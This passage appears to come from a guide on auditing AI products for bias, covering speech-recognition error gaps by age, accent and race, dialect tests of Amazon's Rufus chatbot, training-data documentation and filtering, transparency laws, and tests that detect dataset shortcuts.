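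Error rates can also vary with age. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) measured phoneme error rate, which counts wrong speech sounds instead of wrong words. Rates for speakers under 20 were 8.5 to 9.9 points higher than for older age bands with one model, and 12.2 to 15.9 points higher with another. The older bands did not differ significantly from each other. An audit that compared people under 40 with people over 40 would have grouped teenagers with adults in their twenties and thirties, and might have found little difference.

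### Different responses to different voices

A speech system can treat groups differently even when their word error rates are equal, because it can use other information in the voice. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tested British systems that look for signs of cognitive decline in recorded speech. Word error rates did not differ significantly between people who spoke only English and people who spoke several languages, but the screening models wrongly flagged healthy multilingual people more often. They also tended to overestimate the decline of people with a South Yorkshire accent. A maker who checked only the transcripts would have seen no sign of a problem, though this was a pilot study and may have missed a small difference in word error rate.

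Many newer voice assistants use audio language models, which process the recording directly instead of a transcript. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three of these models with questions spoken in six accents. In head-to-head comparisons, the answers given to Eastern European accents had the lowest win rate, 31.6%, and lost to those for every other accent. The gap in helpfulness scores between the best and worst accents was 0.59 points for one model but only 0.14 for another.

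The result also depended on how the researchers compared the answers. When an AI judge picked the best and worst answer from a group, the results for no accent differed significantly from those for mainstream American English, so the evidence for less helpful answers is weaker than it appears from the head-to-head figure. Any such difference would be hard for a user to notice, since 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties, and a test only for rude replies would have found almost nothing.

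Accent can matter more for some tasks than others. In *VIBE* (2026), which used real recordings, accent affected models' answers most when people asked for advice (an average of 8.25 on the study's measure of bias) and least when the models reviewed job candidates (1.97). The researchers also ranked the models by accent bias on two sets of recordings with different accents and content, and the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.76). This suggests that an accent test can help a maker choose between models even if the accents tested don't exactly match those of its customers.

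Other studies found small effects or benefits. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions. The speaker's gender made relatively little difference, while the language and the order of the options made a large one. In *MMA-ASIA* (2025), an accent sometimes raised accuracy on questions about a particular country's culture. Compared with standard English, an Indonesian accent raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and a Japanese accent raised it by 3.6. The researchers think this happens because accented English often occurs alongside local names and places in the training data. If so, the model is using the accent as a shortcut, which might mislead it when someone with a Japanese accent asks about Britain. The speech was synthetic, so the gains may differ with real speakers.

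### Faces and household objects

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited three companies' systems for classifying faces as male or female. The audit used photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Separate results for gender and skin tone would have understated the problem, because error rates were highest for a specific combination of the two.

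Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies from the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Publicity from the first audit probably encouraged the improvement, though the companies might have made some of it anyway. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison shows that one company's fixes don't carry over to its competitors' systems, so a product maker that buys a face system has to test that particular system.

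Household objects look different around the world. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested commercial image recognition services on photos of such objects from homes in many countries. Accuracy was about 15 to 20 percentage points lower for homes in Somalia and Burkina Faso than for homes in the United States. One service identified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food. In a wealthier home, the soap might have been in a pump bottle beside a sink, and both the bottle and the surroundings would have made it easier to identify.

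In a later study, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 models, including versions of CLIP, and found that accuracy still differed by 7 to 20 points between regions. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. This may be partly because weak models do badly everywhere, which leaves less room for a gap. Even so, progress on standard tests had mostly benefited the regions where models already did well. For an app that describes a user's surroundings, the list should therefore include homes at different income levels as well as homes in different countries.

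### Chatbots and written dialects

Dialect can show up in what people type to a chatbot, even though accent doesn't. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, propose a five-step audit and apply it to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

The first step is to choose a chatbot and a way of querying it. Harvey and colleagues had no automated access to Amazon's chatbot, Rufus, so they typed every question into the Amazon app by hand. The second step is to collect questions that customers might really ask. Amazon had published examples, such as whether a coffee maker was easy to clean.

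In the third step, the auditor rewrites the questions in other dialects, chosen based on where people will use the chatbot and who is likely to get worse service. For Rufus, the researchers chose Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that changes a sentence's grammar using rules based on linguists' records of each dialect. They also removed capital letters, then removed punctuation, and finally added typos. This produced 720 prompts, including the versions in standard American English.

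The fourth step is to define a good answer for the product being tested and collect the responses. Refusing to answer a direct question is poor service from a shopping assistant but may be right for a maths tutor. Harvey and colleagues counted how often Rufus gave a wrong answer, and separately how often it asked for clarification or said it lacked the information. The last step is to compare these counts across dialects.

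Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus answered 6 of 108 product questions incorrectly when they included the verb, but failed on 25 of 36 otherwise identical questions that left it out, because it searched for other products instead of answering. This finding is more useful to a developer than an overall score for each dialect, because it identifies a kind of sentence to add to the training data and to later tests.

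The method works less well for some dialects. Multi-VALUE's source lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English, and many of the Chicano prompts came out identical to the originals. A good result on those prompts is weak evidence of how Rufus would serve Chicano customers. Multi-VALUE also changes grammar much more than vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues stress that such a test can only show bias against text written in a dialect, and that testing how well a chatbot serves the dialect's speakers requires prompts from those speakers. They also warn against using a language model for the rewriting, because these models tend to exaggerate dialect features.

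A chatbot can interpret a dialect correctly and still stereotype people who write in it. A study reported in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) found that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. If a product rates people's writing, for example to sort job applications, the audit should also compare its ratings of the same content in different dialects.

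### What outside audits can and cannot show

Outside auditors can usually only send inputs to a product and record the outputs. They can measure a gap between groups for the inputs they tried and the version they tested, but they can't determine from this why the gap exists, because makers seldom publish their training data.

Rufus's trouble with sentences that are missing a verb, for instance, might come from training data that contained too few of them, or from a separate component that classifies messages as questions or product searches. The remedy would be more varied training data in the first case and a change to that component in the second. Amazon's engineers could find out which cause is responsible, but an outside auditor has to guess from the pattern of errors.

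Harvey and colleagues suggest that auditors can sometimes build a copy of a chatbot, then change one part at a time to see which part affects the results. They copied Amazon's chatbot Rufus using a public OpenAI model and instructions that someone had posted online as belonging to Rufus. The copy and the real chatbot agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, but two chatbots that each express uncertainty in a random 5% of their answers would agree 90.5% of the time. An auditor who relies on a copy should therefore compare its agreement with the level expected by chance. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it couldn't show whether the answers were correct.

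Outside audits are most useful to a maker as a source of things to check. If an audit finds that one shopping assistant fails when a question has no verb, every maker of a shopping assistant can run the same test in an afternoon. The maker can then examine its own training data and components, which the outside auditor could not.

### Whether recording conditions explain the racial gap

The 2020 study of racial differences in speech recognition took its recordings of Black and white speakers from different interview projects, in different parts of the United States. If one project had worse microphones or noisier rooms, sound quality could explain part of the gap between 35% and 19%. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that audio quality varies in the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which supplied the Black speakers' interviews.

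They responded with a more controlled test. All their recordings came from one project in Washington State, and every speaker read words in the same short phrase, "write ... today". There were four speakers from each of four ethnic groups, including the Yakama, a Native American people. The table shows the word error rates of four commercial systems in 2022.

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
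|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The average gap between Black and white speakers was 5 points, compared with 16 in the earlier study, and IBM's system had no gap. The speakers read a list of words, while those in the earlier study were interviewed, and conversation gives people more chances to use dialect features. The results therefore don't show that poor recordings caused the other 11 points.

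Four speakers per group is also very few. If three of the Black speakers had matched the white average error rate of 15%, a fourth with a rate of 35% would have raised the group's average to 20%. Scott and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant, but testing more speakers could still give a noticeably different gap.

The kinds of error provide further evidence. Scott and colleagues tracked eleven pronunciation features, such as whether "cot" and "caught" sound the same, and looked for transcription errors that occurred alongside them. They checked the audio for a sample of 200 errors, and about 85% of those they had attributed to pronunciation showed the expected feature. A poor microphone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. However, the method infers which sounds a system may have confused from the word it wrote, and the researchers accept that this is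 uncertain in modern systems.

The evidence suggests that recording conditions can explain part of a measured racial gap but probably not all of it. A maker can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording every group with the same devices in the same rooms, which helps engineers find the cause of a gap. It should also test each group in the conditions they live in, to learn what customers will experience. If customers with one accent tend to own cheaper phones, the product will serve them worse whether the cause is the accent or the phone.

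When an audit compares two versions of a text, someone should read a sample of the pairs to check that only the feature being tested has changed. Harvey and colleagues examined a collection of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Researchers had used the pairs to test whether language models judge the two dialects differently. But the crowdworkers had often removed swear words and made the sentences more formal. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. A model that judged the original more harshly might have been reacting to the swearing and not the dialect.

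### Choosing subgroups and combinations

A subgroup can be too broad to be useful. In their review of 44 papers, *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) point out that African American English varies with gender, region and age. Early research focused on working-class Black men in cities. A test set with the same focus could give a good result that does not apply to older women in the rural South.

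Even when results for each characteristic look equal, a combination may not be. Suppose a voice assistant has the following error rates, with the same number of speakers in each group:

| | Accent A | Accent B | Both accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Men | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both genders | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a product's error rate were three times as high for women with accent A and men with accent B as for other users, and all four groups were the same size, an auditor who compared women with men, and then accent A with accent B, would find no difference. Real gaps are seldom hidden this completely, but the worst results often occur for particular combinations of traits. Besides *Gender Shades*, Liang and Wassink cite research on four American dialects in which speech recognition worked worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

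There are too many combinations of users and conditions to test them all. Eight accents, two genders, four age bands and three noise levels already make 192, and each needs enough examples for a reliable result. A workable approach is to measure each characteristic separately, then add the combinations there is reason to suspect, such as those suggested by an earlier audit, a pattern in customer complaints or knowledge of how the product works. For example, a child's high voice and a noisy room both make speech harder to recognise, so a smart speaker should be tested on children in noisy rooms.

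The choice of subgroups to check should depend on how much harm a fault could do, as well as on how many customers are in each subgroup. A fault that affects one user in a hundred may deserve more attention than a more common one if it could lead to an injury or a wrong medical record. Small subgroups also have the least influence on the average result, so a maker who doesn't test them separately may miss faults that affect them.

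The auditor should finalise the list of subgroups before looking at any results. Even if a product works equally well for everyone, comparing 20 independent subgroups with the average at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will appear significantly different. Harvey and colleagues used a statistical correction for this. An auditor can still follow up a surprising result in a subgroup that wasn't on the list, but should confirm it with new data. The list should also record which subgroups the maker decided not to test, and why, so that readers of the audit don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

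### When users' characteristics are unknown

Makers often don't know their users' age, ethnicity or first language, and may have good reasons not to ask. The simplest solution is to test the product on volunteers who provide these details. Public speech recordings can help, but suitable ones are scarce. Metzger and colleagues found 39 collections of accented English and could use only four of them. Many had no accent labels, no speakers with a standard accent for comparison, or too many noisy recordings. A maker with customers in many countries will probably have to collect some recordings itself.

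Another option is to guess users' characteristics from their voices, names or photos, but wrong guesses distort the results. Suppose two groups are the same size and a fraction e of each ends up in the wrong one. If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with how well the product works, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

If guessing puts 20% of people in the wrong group, a true gap of 10 points would look like 6. Guessing can also make the gap look larger than it is for the whole group, if it picks out only people with strong accents and the product has most trouble with them. Guessing someone's ethnicity may also be intrusive, even if the guess is right.

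An auditor can often measure the feature that causes the failures without knowing who the users are. A smart speaker can record the level of background noise, a camera can record how dark a picture is, and a program can pick out written questions that have no verb. Such a check would have revealed Rufus's failures on those questions even if Amazon had known nothing about its customers' dialects.

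This approach only finds problems with features someone has decided to measure, and it can't show which communities those problems affect. A maker could measure noise, speaking speed and pitch and still miss a group whose vowels the system confuses. Tests with volunteers who describe themselves are therefore still necessary, and the measured features can help explain any gap those tests find.

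## Auditing where the data came from and whom they cover

An auditor can compare the training data with the list of users and conditions. A sensible order is to establish where each part of the data came from and whether the people in it consented, read the documentation or write it if there is none, count what the data contain, compare the counts with the list, and record what remains unknown. The history comes before the counts because it shows what they mean. For example, 10,000 recordings of children might come from 10,000 children or from ten who each read 1,000 sentences.

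### Origin and consent

A smart speaker's training data might combine audiobooks, recordings bought from a vendor and commands from customers who agreed to share them. Each source leaves out different people. Most audiobook narrators are adults who speak clearly, and current customers don't include anyone who gave up on the previous model. For each source, the auditor should ask who collected the data, when, from whom, under what licence and with what consent. Only the people who handled the data can answer these questions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can tell by querying a model whether the people in its training data had consented.

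According to Sony AI's *What If Fairness Started at the Dataset Level?* (2025), images of people in datasets are often scraped from the web without consent and lack demographic details, so an auditor can't count groups directly. Asking for consent can also leave some groups underrepresented. Suppose children make up 12% of a smart speaker's users and everyone uses it equally often. If 60% of adults agree to share their recordings but only 20% of parents agree on behalf of a child, children supply 4.3% of the recordings. The maker can pay volunteers to provide the missing recordings, and should document the consent rates so that later users of the data know why children were underrepresented.

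### Dataset documentation

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes three popular formats for documenting datasets. A datasheet contains answers to more than fifty questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, suitable uses and maintenance. A data statement, designed for language data, records which varieties of a language are present and who the speakers were. A dataset nutrition label gives numbers, such as how often each age band occurs and how often it occurs with each accent.

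Dataset cards, also called data cards, are summaries that accompany the data. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, provides a standard template for these cards. Machine-readable descriptions put similar facts into fixed fields. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, allows programs to read a dataset's licence, files and columns. A company could use it to search thousands of speech datasets for those that record speakers' ages, but the search wouldn't show whether the ages are right.

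Much of this documentation is missing in practice. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had something in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) looked more closely at the content of 321 cards. Ten of the template's 19 subsections were each empty in at least 57% of the cards, and only 18% of the cards identified the data's source. Both studies are about three years old, so current rates may differ.

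Good documentation helps only if people read it. Many studies use German Credit, a small set of loan records, to test whether algorithms treat men and women equally. Fabris and colleagues point out that they do so even though existing documentation shows that the borrowers' sex can't be reliably recovered from the data.

Documentation also tends to leave out the reasons for decisions. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that developers build datasets by trial and error and then describe the process as if it had been orderly. A dataset card may state that a filter removed 30% of recordings as too noisy, but not who chose the threshold or what alternatives they considered. If most of those recordings came from homes with children, an auditor would need to know why the developers chose that threshold.

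*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, reports more of its data's limitations than most papers do. The collection covers only standard Somali, leaving out Maay Maay, which many people in southern Somalia speak, and its quality filter gives low scores to news with many Somali names. A native speaker judged all 20 documents in a random sample to be well formed. This check is weaker than it sounds, because even if 14% of the collection were malformed, a sample of 20 would have a 5% chance of containing no malformed documents.

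### Counting when nobody recorded the group

When records don't state a speaker's age or dialect, auditors often use a classifier, a program that guesses the group from the text, sound or image. Wrong guesses distort counts as well as measured gaps in performance, most of all for rare groups. If it finds a fraction s of the records that belong to a group and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

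measured share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share).

Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of documents, and the classifier flags 80% of these (s) but also 1% of the rest (f). The measured share is 1.79%, and more than half of the flagged documents don't contain the dialect. An auditor who estimates s and f from a hand-labelled sample can estimate the true share as (measured share − f) ÷ (s − f).

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier in *Data Caricatures* to look for African American English in 12 open text collections of the kind developers use to train chatbots. Three native speakers then judged 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out from C4, a large collection of web pages. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23.0% of those where it was at least 90% confident. Many of the mistakes were lists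 of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier was trained on Twitter posts, so the auditing tool itself had dataset bias.

### Comparing the counts with a target

The table compares 100,000 recordings with the people a maker expects to use its speaker.

| Group | Expected users | Recordings | Recordings ÷ users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, English as first language | 70% | 88% | 1.26 |
| Adults, English as second language | 18% | 10.5% | 0.58 |
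| Children | 12% | 1.5% | 0.125 |

Children make up 1.5% of the recordings, one-eighth of the 12% target. To reach 12% without deleting any recordings, the maker would need about 11,900 more recordings of children. Subtracting the current number of children's recordings from 12% of the current total gives only 10,500, which is too few because each new recording also increases the total.

The expected shares are estimates, so a range may represent them better than a single figure. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) proposes upper and lower limits on each category's share of the training data. For example, children's recordings might have to make up 10% to 20% of the total. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show that staying within the limits makes a product work better.

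Matching proportions is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance. How well a model learns depends on the number and variety of examples as well as their share, and 1.5% of ten million recordings is 150,000, which may be enough. But children's speech is harder to recognise, so even 12% of the recordings may be too few.

Even correctly counted examples can misrepresent a group. Deas and colleagues' annotators recognised features of African American English in some C4 texts, but thought 51% of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which ones. Adding more text like this would increase the count but might make a chatbot worse at understanding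 real speakers. The ratios in the table are therefore most useful for deciding which groups to test first.

### Web-scale collections

Deas and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a collection with little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that look educational. The classifier's errors make both figures rough, but they are unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. The researchers compare such shares with the makeup of the US population. For a chatbot maker, a better target is the share of customers' messages that will be in the dialect, since many of its speakers write in standard English.

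One version of C4 excludes any page containing a word from a list of banned terms. This filter cut the collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the number that a classifier flagged as African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Some of the removed pages were offensive, as intended, but others were ordinary writing that contained a listed word.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters on equal numbers of texts in African American and standard English from RedPajama-v2, and 13 of them favoured standard English. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose texts where the classifier was at least 80% confident, and at that level most of the C4 texts hadn't contained the dialect. Some of the filters may have been rejecting lists of rappers' names. In a second experiment, most filters favoured transcripts of real conversations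 in the dialect over song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, so the researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify the creators' locations, jobs and interests, rather than guessing who they were from how they wrote. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. For most filters, they examined what would happen if a developer discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of pages.

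CLD2, a program that checks whether a page is in English, removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe, even though every page had already passed a different English check. Some of the removed pages contained names of products, people or places that the program misclassified as another language, and others were partly in a second language. Asian pages still had the lowest scores on every language filter after the researchers controlled for topic.

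The quality filters' scores depended heavily on subject matter. One filter, a copy of the one used for GPT-3, gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit. It put 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth and 37% of game developers' pages in the top tenth. A home-repair assistant trained on the filtered data would have missed much of what home inspectors have written.

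Some effects surprised the researchers. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) had found that GPT-3's filter favoured school newspapers from wealthier areas, but Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's economic output and its pages' scores. A developer has to measure what a filter removes because its effects are hard to guess. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, but developers usually apply several in a row, and the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

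Filters for image collections have similar effects. Many developers use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption and discard the poor matches, so the data may lose pictures of any group that CLIP recognises badly. A 2024 audit by Hong and colleagues, cited by Lucy and colleagues, examined DataComp, a large public pool of captioned images. It found that this procedure excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. *FineVision* (2025) cites evidence that keeping only English captions makes models worse for poorer groups but raises their scores on tests that focus on Western countries. A developer who chose filters by those scores would see the English-only filter as an improvement.

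One remedy is to read what a filter is about to discard. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes inspecting examples close to the cut-off and setting a separate threshold for each source in a Dutch collection, because a language filter might score dialects as "less Dutch". *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) recommends separating invalid examples from those that are hard but valid, such as a clear recording in which someone switches between two languages. A speech filter that discards both will remove examples of the conditions in which the product most needs training.

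An audit is also incomplete if it covers a chatbot's web text but not its later training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traced a preference for American English from web text through later training data to the models' answers.

### Searching very large text collections

A collection of a trillion words is too large for anyone to read, but a program can index it. Infini-gram, a public search tool, sorts every word position in a collection alphabetically by the text that starts there. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. An auditor can use it to count how often a town, a brand or a regional word appears, without downloading the collection.

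However, exact search misses variants. Deas and colleagues looked for rap lyrics by checking whether documents shared runs of eight or more word pieces with known songs, and found them in about 12% of the C4 documents flagged as African American English. They treat this as a minimum, because censored words and spellings such as "goin" prevent a match. A phrase search also cannot count people who write about ordinary subjects in ordinary words.

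### When the maker won't share the data

Most product makers build on models whose training data they can't see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, 20 of them about data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the least transparent topics. The index had changed its questions, so part of the drop may be because the new ones were harder. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed more than those that sell to consumers. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a buyer can't rule out that a high test score partly reflects memorised answers.

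Downloadable models are not much better in this respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full account of the data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Since January 2026, California has required makers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 categories, including data sources and cleaning. According to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), the requirement also covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model, so it could apply to the maker of a consumer chatbot. In its guide to the law, the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, describes OpenAI's disclosure as short and Anthropic's as more structured.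 Orr finds early disclosures too vague to show how a dataset might affect particular groups.

The European Union also requires a public summary of a model's training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The number should grow, because enforcement began in August 2026 and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The official template covers sources, user data and the removal of illegal content, but not how many children are in the data, so a buyer will have to ask for that separately.

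Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, and each one answers different questions.

| What the maker provides | What a buyer can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Stated sources, languages and filters | Whether the statements are true |
| A yes-or-no search | Whether a particular text is in the data | How large any group's share is |
| A sample | What some of the records look like | Whether the rest are similar |
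| All the data | Counts for every recorded group | Characteristics that nobody recorded |

A sample is much more useful if the buyer can choose it at random. If a random sample of 1,000 recordings contains no children, the buyer can be 95% confident that children make up less than about 0.3% of the data. The buyer can conclude almost nothing from a sample the maker chose. Shen and colleagues note that statistical tests can help check whether a model was trained on the records its maker disclosed, but that it is very hard to check whether the maker left others out.

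A buyer with no access to the data can still ask for a contract that requires the developer to provide counts for each group on the buyer's list, disclose the thresholds of any filters and give notice when the data change. If the developer refuses, the buyer should treat coverage as unknown and test every group itself.

### A checklist for the data audit

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) lists 44 requirements. Seven deal directly with data or access to it and can serve as a checklist. The questions in the second column apply them to a smart speaker.

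| Requirement | Question for the maker |
|---|---|
| Coverage and sufficiency | Are there enough recordings of each group, room and microphone on the list? |
| Description, provenance and lineage | Where did each recording come from, and who changed it afterwards? |
| Data quality | Has anyone checked for errors, missing values and test recordings that also appear in training? |
| Subgroups and sources of bias | Which groups are scarce, and why? |
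| Effect of data processing | Did filtering, cleaning or added examples improve results for the groups they were meant to help? |
| Audit access | Which data, documents and internal test results can the auditor see? |
| External components and suppliers | Which bought-in models and datasets does the speaker rely on, and what is unknown about them? |

The researchers screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and drew 43 requirements from them. They then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the list and received 128 usable responses. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements had strong support. The requirement about suppliers came from two respondents' comments, so nobody has rated it. Agreement is easy to get, since few professionals would object to checking data for errors, and the people who responded may be unusually keen on auditing. The researchers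 have not tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults.

A maker can answer all seven questions and still have gaps, so the audit should end with a record of what nobody could find out, why, and what the maker will do about it. For example, if a vendor never asked the people it recorded for their first language, the maker should list the share who learned English as a second language as "unknown", not "0%", and commit in the record to testing the smart speaker on volunteers from that group.

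## Finding wrong labels and misleading cues in the data

A dataset can contain enough recordings of every group and still have wrong labels or misleading cues that counting recordings would not reveal. To find these faults, auditors train models on all or part of the data and test what they can do. Most of these methods need few resources, but they only flag possible faults, which a person still has to check.

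### Training a model to tell datasets apart

In 2011 the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros mixed images from 12 datasets and trained a model to name the dataset each image came from. The model was right much more often than the roughly 8% expected from guessing, so the datasets were not all fair samples of the same visual world. Models trained on one dataset also did poorly on the others.

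A product maker can use the same test to compare its training data with the recordings customers will send. The maker takes equal numbers of recordings from the training data and from trial customers' homes, trains a model to tell the two sets apart, and scores it on recordings not used to train it. Accuracy well above 50% means the two sets differ in some way.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with a million images from each of three large modern collections. YFCC consists of photos from Flickr, while CC and DataComp come from the wider web. A neural network identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. As a control, Liu and He split one collection at random into fake "datasets". With enough images, the network could no longer learn to tell these apart, so a high score requires a real difference between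 collections.

Researchers disagree about which difference between the image collections lets a network tell them apart. Twenty experts who tried to identify which collection an image came from averaged only 45.4%, while a network with just 7,000 weights scored 72.4%. These results led Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, to doubt that the task required any understanding of the pictures. They noticed that typical image sizes differ between the collections, and that resizing an image to fit the network leaves faint traces of its original size.

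They tested this by showing trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures at each of two sizes. At 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks attributed 75–83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, that share fell to 23–26%. In another experiment, they shrank each real image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88–89%, higher than on the images themselves.

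Finally, they had an algorithm sort the images into three groups by content, without giving it the collection each image came from. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier score implied.

The textures are convincing evidence that the networks use image size. The experiment with shrunken images is weaker evidence, because shrinking also removes fine detail, so the differences contain outlines of objects as well as traces of resizing. The sorting experiment probably understates how much the collections' content differs, because an algorithm that makes three groups splits the pictures by their most prominent differences, and the collections may differ in other ways.

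Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) provide better evidence on content in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They used an AI model to caption each image, then trained a text classifier on the captions alone. The classifier named the source correctly 63.8% of the time from short captions and 66.1% from long ones. Image size can't explain much of this accuracy, although a caption might occasionally mention blur. So the critics are right that the 84.7% figure exaggerates the difference in content, but the difference is still large.

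An auditor can do the same by running the test on the original data, then on captions or transcripts of it. If the score is high only on the original data, the difference probably lies in how people recorded or processed the data. That can still matter, for example if most photos of couriers came from one model of camera. The test needs fairly little data, since Saleknia and Sabokrou reached 84–87% with only 10,000 training images per collection.

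The test also works on text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that networks can identify which web collection a passage came from by its formatting, vocabulary and content. But according to the paper, the method struggles when two datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions. In the earlier smart speaker example, children made up 12% of users but 1.5% of recordings. If nothing else differed, the best possible rule would attribute every child to the users and every adult to the training data, and it would be right only 55% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the training data can appear to match the users despite an eightfold shortage of children.

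### Hiding part of the input

In a partial-input test, an auditor trains a model on a part of each example that should not be enough to give the answer. If the model does much better than guessing, the data contain a shortcut.

The classic example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. The second sentence alone should not be enough to answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentences. It got 67.0% of answers right on SNLI, a widely used dataset, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On the more varied MultiNLI dataset, it scored 52–54%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common answer.

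The cause was how people wrote the sentences. Crowdworkers saw a first sentence and had to write a second one for each possible answer. To make a false sentence, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "no". To make a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged these replacements, because their example of a true sentence was about "animals outdoors".

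Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into an easy part, which their classifier had answered correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, which concealed a gap between 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

Replacing crowdworkers with a language model does not solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's second sentences scored 72% on SNLI's test set and 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

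For images, the equivalent is to train a model on the background alone. Blank corners were enough to identify people in the face photos described earlier, but many photos have no blank corner. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose applying mathematical transforms to the whole image and comparing the results, since the transforms affect visible content and background traces differently.

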